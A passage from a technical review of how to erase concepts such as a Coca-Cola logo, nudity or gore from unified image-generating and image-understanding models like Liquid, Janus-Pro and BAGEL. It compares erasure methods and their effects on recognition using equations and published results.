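| Janus-Pro's language model | Yes | Everything from the prompt to the image head |
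| Janus-Pro's image head and generation adaptor | No | The choice of each visual token and how it re-enters the model |
| BAGEL's generation expert | No, unless the conversation contains pixel-level image tokens | The denoising, but not the processing of the prompt |

The middle column follows from the published architectures, not from erasure experiments.

### Liquid and Chameleon: no safe layer in the backbone

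Liquid and Chameleon run photographs and generated pictures through the same backbone, so any change to a layer enters the calculation behind every answer.

Most experiments on this question use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds at a fixed scale s:

$$W'=W+s\,BA.$$

For an input vector h, the adapter adds s·B(Ah) to the layer's output. This is zero only when Ah = 0, meaning that h has no component along the few directions A picks out. The adapter could leave recognition intact if this were true of most inputs used for recognition. In Liquid, there is little reason to expect this for the erased concept, because a photo of a can and a generated image of a can are made of the same kind of visual tokens.

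Only changes at the output end of the model are guaranteed to leave recognition intact. Recognition doesn't use the tokenizer's decoder or the output weights for visual tokens, provided the model doesn't reuse those weights as input embeddings, as some language models do. Both have drawbacks as places to erase a concept. Liquid took its tokenizer from Chameleon, so anyone could undo a change to the decoder by restoring the original. Each visual-token output is a single linear function of the backbone's last state, and the same red patch may belong to a can or a tomato, so changing these outputs to erase one could also affect the other. Erasure through these outputs alone appears to be untested.

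### What training one function did to the other

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from sharing weights in four models: Chameleon, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and OmniDiffusion. OmniDiffusion has a fully shared backbone, like Chameleon, but generates an image by filling in masked visual tokens over several rounds.

They trained each model on seven image-understanding tasks in sequence. Six were sets of questions on topics from finance to autonomous driving, and one was captioning. They then taught it to generate 19 new subjects, one after another, with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a particular person or object from a few photographs (here 6 to 10). Unlike erasure, this adds concepts, but in both cases the training covers only generation and the developer wants recognition to stay as it was. In a second experiment, they taught the models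 new subjects first and understanding tasks afterwards.

| Model | Where the DreamBooth adapter sat | Adapter parameters | Effect of generation training on understanding | Effect of understanding training on the learned subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Shared backbone | 39.9 million | −3.6 points | −16.5 points |
| OmniDiffusion | Shared backbone | 43.1 million | −2.4 points | −10.0 points |
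| Janus-Pro | Shared language model | 37.4 million | Almost none | −4.5 points |
| BAGEL | Generation expert's attention weights | 12.6 million | Exactly zero | Within 0.3 points of zero |

The last column uses Q-Align, an automatic score of how well a picture matches its description, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interference falls as a model keeps more of its parameters separate, and the order of the rows is consistent with this. Adapters of similar size in similar places did very different damage to Chameleon and Janus-Pro. One possible reason is that photographs reach Janus-Pro's language model as SigLIP features, which may have little component along the directions an adapter learns from generated tokens. But the comparison includes only four models, and they differ in more than how many parameters they share. Before any training, Chameleon answered only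 26% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Janus-Pro and 60% for BAGEL. Chameleon's DreamBooth training also used three times the learning rate of Janus-Pro's and a tenth of the steps per subject. The study's appendix gives the losses in understanding as averages per stage of training, so they may not be the total losses.

Generation training changed recognition in Janus-Pro, although the gains and losses largely canceled out in the average. Its scores rose by 0.9 points on finance, 2.0 on medicine and 1.4 on remote sensing, and fell by 2.4 on autonomous driving. None of these tests measured whether the models could still recognize the subjects they had just learned to generate, which is the closest equivalent to testing whether a model can still recognize Coca-Cola after the concept has been erased.

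The results in the other direction matter for how long an erasure lasts. Understanding training lowered Chameleon's scores by 16.5 points on its recently learned subjects but only 5.8 on ordinary pictures, so the subjects added by fine-tuning were more fragile than what it learned in pretraining. Erasure also changes the weights after pretraining. If it is as fragile as those subjects, a customer who fine-tunes an erased Chameleon to read medical scans could weaken the erasure without meaning to. The risk would be smaller in Janus-Pro and smallest in BAGEL. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

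### Janus-Pro: a frozen encoder guarantees nothing

A developer can freeze Janus-Pro's recognition encoder during erasure, but the encoder's features still pass through the language model, where *EAR* makes most of its changes.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) in effect tested freezing the image encoder in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA on either text or an image style. Their adapters nominally covered the SigLIP encoder, but neither kind of training passed an image through it, so its adapters stayed at exactly zero. Any effect on recognition therefore had to come from changes to the language model.

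A single run did no damage that they could detect. After they taught the original model an anime style, its scores on POPE, MME (a broad test of questions about images) and MMLU (a test of written knowledge) stayed within sampling noise. The adapters did affect the model, though. A change of under 2% in the weights cut by 76% its perplexity on Welsh text, which measures how poorly it predicts that text.

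Then they chained three runs, each continuing to train the previous run's adapter. The same image training that had been harmless on the original model was now destructive:

| Measure | After training on medical abstracts | After further training on anime images |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| MME score | 1123 | 968 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.481 | 0.440 |
| Perplexity on general English | 11.87 | 1950 |

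Recognition got worse even though the recognition encoder was never changed. In a second chain, which began with Welsh, all three benchmark scores stayed flat after the image run, but perplexity on English rose from 12.16 to 229.8 and the model answered a simple text prompt with only blank space. The damage evidently depends on what the adapter has already learned, so it is hard to predict from one clean result. This matters for erasure because developers usually have more than one concept to remove, and they may receive the second complaint after finishing the first edit.

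Colasurdo and colleagues trace the collapse to the training objective. During an image run, the loss covers only the image head's predictions, so nothing stops the shared weights from drifting in ways that ruin the text head's predictions. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's text predictions, English perplexity ended at 13.53 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the anime style equally well. They tried the penalty only in the Welsh chain, where recognition scores hadn't fallen even without it, so the result supports using it to protect text knowledge but isn't direct evidence that it protects recognition.

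Erasure experiments themselves provide little evidence. Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five object classes, including tench (a fish) and French horn, from Janus-Pro, and its POPE score fell from 87.83 to about 87.5. The small drop suggests that general recognition survived, but it leaves open whether the model could still recognize a tench.

A developer could edit Janus-Pro's image head, generation adaptor and tokenizer decoder with a guarantee that image understanding would not change. The first two clearly contribute substantially to generation, since Janus-Pro learned to generate simple images while its language model was frozen. But editing these parts would remove a concept only after the language model has interpreted the prompt, and no published method seems to take this approach.

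### BAGEL: editing only the generation expert

In BAGEL, whose architecture Deng and colleagues describe, a developer can train the generation expert and leave the understanding expert frozen.

Call a token type U if the understanding expert processes it (text, or an image from the SigLIP2 encoder) and type G if the generation expert does (an image from the autoencoder). At each layer, token i has a vector hᵢ. The expert for its type e(i) turns that vector into a query, a key and a value, and joint attention then combines the values of all the tokens that i may attend to:

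$$q_i=W_Q^{e(i)}h_i,\qquad k_j=W_K^{e(j)}h_j,\qquad v_j=W_V^{e(j)}h_j,\qquad a_i=\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

(The formula leaves out a scaling constant and some normalization.) The token's own expert then uses aᵢ to compute the token's vector for the next layer.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a can and asks for the brand, and the photograph enters only through SigLIP2.

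1. Every token in the conversation is of type U. Their starting vectors come from the text embeddings and the SigLIP2 encoder, neither of which the developer has edited.
2. In the first layer, all queries, keys and values come from the understanding expert's weights, so they are the same as before the edit. The sum contains no contribution from the generation expert.
3. The understanding expert computes the next layer's vectors from unchanged inputs with unchanged weights. The same argument then applies to each later layer.
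4. The text head receives the same final vector as before and assigns the same probability to every possible next word. The chosen word joins the conversation as another token of type U, and the steps repeat.

The answer is therefore exactly the same as the original model's, apart from randomness in sampling and tiny rounding differences between computers, however badly the training has damaged the generation expert. The same is true of text-only questions, so the model's text knowledge is equally safe. When Wang and colleagues trained BAGEL's generation expert, none of the model's understanding scores changed.

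The argument fails once the context contains a token of type G, because later text can attend to it. After BAGEL generates a picture, a clean version of the picture's autoencoder tokens stays in the context. If a user asks for a picture of a kitchen table and then asks what is on it, the sum for each word of the answer includes keys and values from the edited expert. The same happens when the user asks about an uploaded photograph that BAGEL was asked to alter, or even asks an unrelated written question later in the conversation. How much these answers would change is unknown.

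A developer also has to check how the serving software encodes ordinary photographs. *Twins* describes BAGEL as using both kinds of image features for understanding, while Wang and colleagues treat plain understanding as free of autoencoder tokens. The architecture permits either, but the guarantee is exact only when autoencoder tokens are left out. If the software includes them, the developer could restore the guarantee by re-encoding every earlier picture through SigLIP2 alone before the model answers, and recomputing any text that had attended to the old tokens. BAGEL should still work without these tokens, because its developers randomly dropped the clean autoencoder tokens 10% of the time during training.

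The frozen understanding expert also retains all its information about Coca-Cola. When BAGEL processes the prompt "a can of Coca-Cola", the understanding expert computes the prompt's keys and values, so they are identical before and after the edit. They reach the generation expert at every layer. The edit can change only how the generation expert queries them and uses the result.

This leaves less control than Gandikota and colleagues had in Stable Diffusion, where the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values belong to the U-Net and could be trained. In BAGEL the corresponding matrices belong to the understanding expert, and editing them would give up the guarantee. The generation expert must instead learn not to draw the can for any description that the understanding expert can interpret as Coca-Cola, including one that BAGEL produces in its own written reasoning.

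As of October 2026, there appears to be no published erasure experiment on BAGEL or any other unified model with separate experts. The DreamBooth results are a mildly encouraging sign that such an edit is feasible, since training 12.6 million parameters in the generation expert was enough to teach BAGEL new subjects, with a Q-Align score of 81 for the first. But the edit may not last, because the first subject's score had dropped to 9 by the time BAGEL had learned 18 more. Separate experts protect the edit from understanding training, but not from later training of the generation expert.

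### Z-Erase: separating text from image inside shared weights

Some models that only generate images also process text and image tokens with the same weights. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on one of these, Z-Image Turbo, a 6-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. It joins the prompt and image tokens into one sequence and applies the same query, key and value matrices to both.

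Fine-tuning those matrices with older erasure methods made the model produce noise, whichever layers were chosen. This happened because each matrix processes both text and image tokens, so an update meant to change how the model processes the word "nude" also affects every image token. Blocking attention to the unwanted word in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning, removed the concept, but misspelling the word ("Eiffle" for "Eiffel") brought it back.

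Jiang and colleagues solved the collapse with a gate. They trained a LoRA update ΔW but applied it only at the positions of text tokens:

$$h'_{\text{text}}=h_{\text{text}}(W+\Delta W),\qquad h'_{\text{image}}=h_{\text{image}}W.$$

The image tokens keep the original matrices, so the model can still produce a coherent picture. The erasure reaches the image because the image tokens attend to the altered text tokens.

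On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector found 649 exposed body parts in the original model's output and 161 after Z-Erase, which raised FID only from 26.33 to 26.46. ESD's two variants, run inside the same gate, left 362 and 381. UCE, an older method, left 157 but raised FID to 38.38.

Inside the gate, Jiang and colleagues also control each training step so that it can't do much harm to other images. Let g_er be the gradient of the erasure loss, g_pr the gradient of a loss that penalizes changes to unrelated concepts, and ε the increase they will tolerate. The step follows the direction

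$$d=g_{\text{er}}+\lambda\,g_{\text{pr}},\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-g_{\text{er}}\cdot g_{\text{pr}}-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_{\text{pr}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

If the two gradients don't conflict by more than ε, λ is zero and the step is pure erasure. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of the preservation gradient to reduce the conflict to ε. In practice, λ is estimated from recent changes in the loss, which takes less computation. For a unified model, the preservation loss could include recognition of the erased concept, which would make the bound on R_c part of training. But this would control an average over the training examples and wouldn't offer BAGEL's kind of guarantee.

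The gate can't be copied unchanged into a unified model. It edits text tokens, which in Z-Image only describe a picture, so changing them affects only the picture. In Liquid or Janus-Pro, text tokens also carry questions, answers and written knowledge, so the same edits would damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

The reverse arrangement is more promising for Janus-Pro. If an update applied only to tokens that enter through the generation adaptor, it wouldn't affect plain questions about photographs, and the argument for BAGEL would apply here too. In Liquid, uploaded and generated images use the same visual tokens, so token type isn't enough, and the gate would have to depend on whether the model is currently generating an image. These are deductions from the architectures, and the published results for Z-Erase cover only generated images.

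### An adapter that switches off, or merged weights

A LoRA adapter can do this in any of these models, since the software can add or omit the term s·BA for each request. If the adapter is on only when the model generates images, questions about photographs run on the original weights and get the original answers. Colasurdo and colleagues also switched the adapter off during training, to get the frozen reference model their penalty needed. The adapter takes little storage. One like Wang and colleagues trained for Janus-Pro adds about half a percent to the 7-billion-parameter model.

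Unlike an edit to BAGEL's generation expert, the adapter can also change how the model processes the prompt. But because models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, switching the adapter off isn't enough. The software also has to recompute any results stored while the adapter was on, or they would carry its influence into later answers. If the model plans its picture in writing first, the developer must also decide whether the adapter should be on while the model writes the plan.

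The serious weakness of a switchable adapter is that anyone who has the model files can delete it and fully restore the original generator. Stable Diffusion's first safety filter had the same weakness. Such an adapter is therefore reasonable for a hosted service, where users have no access to the weights, but offers almost no protection in a model released for download.

A developer can merge the adapter by computing W + s·BA once and releasing only the result, so users have no separate adapter to delete. In Liquid's backbone or Janus-Pro's language model, merging also makes the edit permanent for recognition, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. But in BAGEL, a developer could merge an adapter into the generation expert alone and keep the guarantee for plain questions. Merging helps only if the original weights are not available elsewhere. The original Janus-Pro and BAGEL weights are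 already public, so merging makes sense mainly for models that developers have not yet released.

Merging several adapters also weakens them. When Shakibania and colleagues merged adapters for one or two object classes into Janus-Pro, the detector found none of the erased objects. With three, four and five classes, the average detection rate rose to 12%, 25% and 48%. Jiang and colleagues give each of N merged adapters a weight of 1/N, because adding them at full strength tends to damage general abilities, but this leaves each concept with only a fraction of its original suppression.

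Another approach puts the unwanted knowledge, rather than the suppression, in the removable part. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* for language models built from many small expert networks. They added new experts, let hazardous text update only those and general text update only the original ones, then removed the new experts before release. In Qwen3.5, this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, and further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it only to 42.8%. With the best method that suppresses knowledge in place, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after fine-tuning.

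If this worked for image generation, the downloaded files would contain neither an adapter to delete nor the removed experts. But the ability to draw Coca-Cola would have to move into the new experts while the ability to recognize it stayed in the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues separated hazardous subjects from general ones, which is easier than separating two uses of the same concept.

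## Training the model to stop generating the concept

After choosing which weights to change, a developer needs a training target, which is the prediction the model should make in place of Coca-Cola. ESD computes this target for diffusion models by reversing the effect of the prompt. EAR and Obliviate adapt that idea to unified models that generate visual tokens.

### Why ESD fails one token at a time

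At each position in a picture, Liquid, Emu3 and Janus-Pro compute a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the codebook. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The obvious way to translate ESD is to put logits where it has noise predictions. The frozen teacher generates one picture, with visual tokens x̂, from the prompt c, and another, with tokens x̄, from the empty prompt. The target at position k is then

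$$z^{(k)}_{\text{target}}=z(\bar x_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[z(\hat x_{<k},c)-z(\bar x_{<k},\varnothing)\big].$$

Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, and the training program uses them to pick one token. A cross-entropy loss, −log p(token), then makes the student more likely to produce that token.

In Stable Diffusion, the teacher makes both predictions for the same half-finished picture, so they differ only because of the prompt. In the direct translation to Liquid, each prediction continues its own sequence, so the two belong to different pictures. By the 500th of Liquid's 1,024 tokens, the first picture might be halfway down a can and the second halfway down a mountain. Subtracting one set of logits from the other then compares a can with a mountain, so the result is a poor measure of what the words "Coca-Cola" contributed. Shakibania and colleagues measured this divergence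 and blame it for the collapse of Liquid's image generation.

Most visual tokens also don't depict the concept. A diffusion model predicts the whole picture at every step, so every ESD update includes the can. A visual token covers only one small patch. If the can is 8 tokens wide and 16 high, it takes up 128 of the 1,024 tokens, so a token chosen at random has a one in eight chance of depicting it. Updates on the other tokens change how the model draws tables and walls. *EAR* reports that applying ESD to random patches in Janus-Pro made the images lose local coherence, and that a model trained to forget "nudity" still drew nude figures when the prompt said "naked".

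### EAR: paired prompts and windows of tokens

EAR, published in June 2025 and tested on Janus-Pro-7B, replaces the empty prompt with a surrogate prompt. For the target prompt "a church beside a lake", the surrogate might be "a meadow beside a lake". The teacher processes both prompts and the student processes only the first. If f* is the teacher's output and f the student's, the stated aim is

$$f(p_{\text{target}})\;\leftarrow\;f^*(p_{\text{surrogate}})-\eta\,\big[f^*(p_{\text{target}})-f^*(p_{\text{surrogate}})\big],$$

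with η set to 1. An empty prompt tells the model nothing about the lake, whereas the surrogate keeps it in the picture.

EAR doesn't update the weights after each token. Its windowed gradient accumulation divides the 576 tokens into consecutive windows and adds up the loss over each window W before changing anything:

$$L_W=\sum_{t\in W}\big\lVert h_t^{\text{student}}-h_t^{\text{surrogate}}\big\rVert^2,$$

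where h_t is the model's output at token t. If the total is below 0.05, thresholded loss masking throws that window's update away. A small loss means the student's output for the target prompt already resembles the teacher's output for the surrogate, as it should in the part of the picture where both prompts describe the same lake. When EAR's developers removed the threshold, images from unrelated prompts got worse.

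The best window length was 24 tokens for Van Gogh's style, 48 for churches and 100 for nudity. Janus-Pro's pictures are 24 tokens wide, so these windows span one row, two rows and slightly more than four. *EAR* suggests that the right length depends on how much of the picture a concept covers. Van Gogh's style fits this explanation badly, because it covers the whole picture but needed the shortest window. Three concepts are too few to predict the right length for a new one, such as a logo, so a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

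The paper is inconsistent about which parts of the model were trained. One passage says the experiments mainly changed the query, key and value projections, but the implementation details say they changed every module in the first five layers of the backbone. The layer ablation, which compares runs that trained different numbers of layers, refers to the "top" five, which usually means the layers nearest the output. In that comparison, four layers were too few to remove the concept, eight or ten damaged unrelated images, and five gave the best compromise. Recognition uses both ends of the backbone, so the edit could affect it under either reading, but a developer can't tell which stage of processing photographs would change. The descriptions of the loss also conflict. The stated aim is to push the student away from the target concept, but the window formula omits that push, and a third passage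 describes a cross-entropy loss. The released code is a better guide for anyone reproducing EAR.

The training pairs for churches and Van Gogh came from the paper's own pipeline, Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter (ECGVF). It exists because one word captures only part of a concept, as the "naked" example showed. Six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each wrote ten pairs in each of three rounds, for a total of 180 pairs before filtering. Janus-Pro then generated images from both prompts in every pair, and a classifier checked the images for the concept. The filter discarded a pair if the target prompt failed to produce the concept or the surrogate still produced it.

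| Erased concept | Images with the concept, before | After | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.70% | 24.82% | 25.37 | 50.42 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.37 | 29.63 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.37 | 32.33 |

The nudity result is by far the worst, both in how much of the concept remains and in the damage to other images, but this doesn't show that nudity is harder to erase. The training prompts for this run came from an existing dataset, CoPro, without the visual filter, and EAR's developers acknowledge that many of these samples were noisy or invalid. The test was also harder, because the 1,539 prompts in the Six-CD benchmark hint at nudity through metaphor, while the test prompts for churches and Van Gogh name the concept outright.

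Some apparently safe results on Six-CD are failures to understand the prompt. For a wide range of its prompts, Janus-Pro drew nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, both before and after erasure. These pictures count as free of nudity, so the overall rates understate how often the original and erased models produce nudity when they understand the prompt.

### Obliviate: two predictions for one picture

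Obliviate, which Shakibania and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps ESD's empty prompt and fixes the drift between pictures. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The teacher generates a complete picture from a prompt such as "Coca-Cola logo". Call its visual tokens x̂.
2. The teacher processes that same sequence twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and computes logits at every position both times.
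3. The two sets of logits are combined into a target for each position.
4. The student processes the same sequence with the prompt, and the loss moves its predictions toward the targets.

The target differs from the direct translation only in that both predictions now share one prefix, x̂:

$$z^{(k)}_{\text{target}}=z^*(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[z^*(\hat x_{<k},c)-z^*(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)\big],\qquad p^{(k)}_{\text{target}}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z^{(k)}_{\text{target}}\big).$$

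The prediction with the empty prompt is no longer strictly unconditional, since the subject is already recognizable from a half-drawn can. Shakibania and colleagues observe that the teacher still tends to drift toward a more neutral picture without a prompt, while the prompt keeps it drawing the brand. The difference between the two predictions therefore identifies the tokens that the words "Coca-Cola" still affect.

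Suppose the codebook has only three entries: a patch of the logo, a patch of plain red and a patch of silver. With the prompt, the teacher's logits are (3, 1, 0). With the empty prompt they are (1, 1, 1). If η = 1, the target is

$$(1,1,1)-\big[(3,1,0)-(1,1,1)\big]=(-1,1,2).$$

| Patch | Probability with the prompt | With the empty prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
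| Plain red | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Silver | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The logo patch drops from 0.84 to 0.04, as intended. But the silver patch also rises to 0.71, more than twice its probability under the empty prompt, because the prompt had made silver less likely and the formula reverses that too. With η = 2, the target logits are (−3, 1, 3) and silver reaches 0.88. A larger η therefore favors whatever the prompt had made least likely, rather than bringing the model closer to what it would have drawn without the prompt. This may be one reason that strong settings can spoil pictures.

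For a token that depicts the wall behind the can, the logits might be (2, 1, 0) with or without the prompt. The bracket is then zero, so the target is also (2, 1, 0) for any η. The target leaves the prediction unchanged because there is nothing to erase.

To make use of this, Shakibania and colleagues needed a loss that compares whole distributions. They chose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and averaged it over all N tokens of the picture:

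$$L=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(k)}_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p^{(k)}_{\text{student}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

When training starts, the student is identical to the teacher, and its loss is about 2.1 at the logo token and exactly zero at the wall token. Training therefore concentrates on the logo without needing EAR's threshold.

A cross-entropy loss with a single target token has no such limit. At the wall token, the most likely patch has a probability of 0.67. If the training program picks that patch as the target, the loss rewards the student for raising 0.67 toward 1, even though the original prediction was fine. Drawing the target token at random gives the right result on average but adds noise at every position. On Liquid, replacing KL with cross-entropy raised FID from 15.41 to 23.24, compared with 14.24 for the original model.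 The change affected erasure much less, and cross-entropy did slightly better on one of the four nudity tests.

Training on a full picture is also efficient. Because the sequence x̂ already exists, a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in one pass, so a single update to Liquid uses 1,024 targets. In an experiment on Liquid, full-picture training removed the Coca-Cola logo within 20 updates. Training on one token per update, with the same shared prefix, had not removed it after 40 updates.

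### What Obliviate removed

Shakibania and colleagues trained LoRA adapters that cover most of each model's layers, including the backbone. Removing Coca-Cola from the Liquid model took 30 updates, and removing nudity took 1,000. The table gives the concept detection rate before and after erasure, in percent.

| Concept and test prompts | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 91.58 → 3.15 | 82.10 → 11.57 | 55.79 → 1.05 |
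| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 45.82 → 3.73 | 45.91 → 4.97 | 62.08 → 18.11 |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 87.65 → 39.06 | 86.94 → 56.78 | 94.74 → 77.83 |
| Coca-Cola | 94.60 → 5.22 | 98.74 → 4.14 | 87.77 → 0.18 |

Ring-A-Bell is a set of prompts that its designers optimized to get past erasure. The rates are consistent with one image for each of 95 prompts, which would mean that Liquid went from 87 nude images to 3. However, the designers worked against Stable Diffusion and had no access to the erased Liquid. Prompts tailored to the erased model would be a tougher test, which Shakibania and colleagues leave to future work. After erasure, Janus-Pro produced nudity less often for the Ring-A-Bell prompts (1%) than for those in T2I-RiskyPrompt (18%), a benchmark of risky requests that people have checked.

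Gore was much harder to remove. After erasure, Janus-Pro's images still triggered the detector, Q16, on more than three quarters of the prompts. Q16 responds to disturbing content in general, so it might still flag a picture with the blood removed. But this can't fully explain the result, because Liquid's rate was 39% with the same detector and prompt set.

On Coca-Cola, Obliviate nearly eliminated the logo in all three models. The 0.18% rate for Janus-Pro is one image out of 556. Three vision-language models checked each image for the logo, with instructions to answer no if unsure, and the majority answer counted. Individually, they found the logo in 0%, 3.8% and 4.1% of Janus-Pro's images, and a fourth model, Gemini 3 Flash, found it in 1.1%. The exact rate depends on the judge, but the reduction was very large with all of them.

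Shakibania and colleagues think logos suit their loss especially well. Many different combinations of tokens can depict the same logo, since designers make logos to stay recognizable when distorted. Training against one token leaves the alternatives available, while a KL target can lower the probability of all of them together. The results of their simplest baseline are consistent with this. It fine-tunes the model to respond to a prompt containing the brand with the image it would have generated if the brand were left out, and the logo still appeared in 32% of Janus-Pro's images and 64% of Emu3-Gen's. But that baseline also lacks ESD's push away from the concept, so the KL loss may not account for the whole difference. On Van Gogh's style, which has no compact mark to remove, the same baseline erased slightly more than Obliviate did on Emu3-Gen.

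After nudity erasure, FID rose from 14.24 to 15.41 on Liquid and from 12.14 to 15.33 on Emu3-Gen, and stayed level on Janus-Pro. The strength η largely controls this cost:

| Model | η | Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 1 | 7.01% | 1.05% | 14.72 |
| Liquid | 2 | 3.73% | 3.15% | 15.41 |
| Liquid | 4 | 6.48% | 4.21% | 16.48 |
| Emu3-Gen | 1 | 4.97% | 11.57% | 15.33 |
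| Emu3-Gen | 2 | 2.58% | 5.26% | 25.62 |
| Janus-Pro | 1 | 33.48% | 1.05% | 12.56 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 18.11% | 1.05% | 12.31 |
| Janus-Pro | 12 | 20.43% | 0.00% | 13.08 |

On Emu3-Gen, doubling η roughly halved the remaining nudity but made other images far worse. On Janus-Pro, η could be ten times as high without worsening FID, perhaps because the model's predictions with and without the prompt differ less. On Liquid, raising η above 2 helped little. In the Ring-A-Bell column for Liquid, the settings differ by about three images, too few to rank them. A developer would have to tune η for each model, and also the wording of the prompt that defines the target, which had a large effect on the results.

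### A second look at EAR, and at erasing several concepts

Shakibania and colleagues also tested EAR on Janus-Pro. They used EAR's released weights for erasing nudity, and used its official code to train new versions for erasing gore and Coca-Cola.

| Measure on Janus-Pro | Original | EAR | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 62.08% | 28.33% | 18.11% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 55.79% | 11.58% | 1.05% |
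| FID after nudity erasure | 12.39 | 31.63 | 12.31 |
| Gore | 94.74% | 88.06% | 77.83% |
| Coca-Cola | 87.77% | 85.61% | 0.18% |

These FID values can't be compared with the ones in *EAR* because the two papers used different reference images. But erasing nudity with EAR roughly doubled FID in *EAR* and multiplied it by about 2.5 in the re-test, so the damage is well established. Shakibania and colleagues also saw that the images had become less varied and followed their prompts less closely.

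The Coca-Cola result deserves more caution, because a rival team ran EAR on a new concept and may not have found its best settings. EAR left the logo almost untouched, although it removed 89% of churches in its own paper. It needs a window length suited to each concept, and its creators never published one for a logo. Even so, needing this much tuning makes EAR less useful to a developer who must act quickly on a trademark complaint.

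Neither method convincingly handles long lists of concepts. When Shakibania and colleagues merged their adapters for five object classes, the average detection rate rose back to 47.56%, almost two thirds of the original model's 75.76%. They didn't report training a single adapter on all five classes together, which seems the natural next experiment because each update could then take account of the others.

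### Adding recognition to the loss

EAR and Obliviate train only on generating pictures from prompts. Their losses include no photographs or questions about photographs, so they don't directly penalize damage to recognition. Liquid and Janus-Pro also use the edited weights for recognition, so any protection of recognition in these models is a by-product of keeping the changes small.

A developer could add the missing term with the teacher that is already there. Take photographs s of Coca-Cola cans, each with a question q, and let the teacher write the answer a, one token at a time. The student is then penalized when its predictions for that answer differ from the teacher's:

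$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid s,q,a_{<m})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,q,a_{<m})\big).$$

M is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ sets the weight of recognition relative to erasure. The photographs should also include plain red cans, as the test for R_c does. Colasurdo and colleagues used a penalty of much the same form to preserve Janus-Pro's text predictions, which let the model learn a new image style without losing its ability to use English.

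It isn't clear how much the extra term would weaken erasure. In Liquid, a photograph of the can and a generated picture of it are made of the same visual tokens, so the two terms could push the same weights in opposite directions. Neither EAR nor Obliviate tested a term like this.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

Another approach gives the model two pictures and trains it to prefer one. *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tried this on LlamaGen and then on FLUX.1-dev, neither of which is a unified model. LlamaGen generates visual tokens one by one but can't answer questions about images, and FLUX.1-dev is a text-to-image model that uses flow matching.

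To erase nudity, LlamaGen first generates a picture that contains it. A vision-language model writes a caption of that picture and leaves out the nudity, and LlamaGen draws a second picture from the caption. The two pictures should then share everything except the unwanted concept. Training raises the probability of the clean picture y⁺ relative to the original model and lowers that of the other, y⁻:

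$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p^*(y^+\mid c)}-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p^*(y^-\mid c)}\right).$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train language models on human preferences, except that it divides the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the number of tokens, |y|. Without this division, training collapsed on sequences as long as those for pictures. The training also drops words from the prompt at random, which forces the model to rely on the difference between the pictures and should help it handle wordings it hasn't seen.

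The number of nude body parts that a detector found in LlamaGen's images fell from 269 to 46, on prompts that often only imply nudity. In FLUX.1-dev's images, it fell from 605 to 190. *Uni-AdaVD* (July 2026) gives *VCE* and *EAR* as its two examples of fine-tuning methods for models that generate images token by token. The preference loss needs only token probabilities, so a developer could apply it to Liquid or Janus-Pro, but the published results don't cover either model.

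### When the model predicts a velocity

BAGEL generates by flow matching, which avoids both of the problems that defeated ESD in Liquid. It refines the whole picture at every step, so each update includes the can, and the teacher can make both of its predictions for the same partly finished picture x_t. ESD's formula carries over with a velocity v in place of each noise prediction:

$$v_{\text{target}}=v^*(x_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\,\big[v^*(x_t,c)-v^*(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

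The constant γ plays the same role as η. For the prompt "Coca-Cola can", the training target steers the image away from a can instead of toward one.

The formula transfers easily, but the results are disappointing. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran ESD on FLUX.1-dev and asked for nude images in plain words. ESD reduced the share of images with detectable nudity only from 77% to 56%, while their own method reduced it to 10%.

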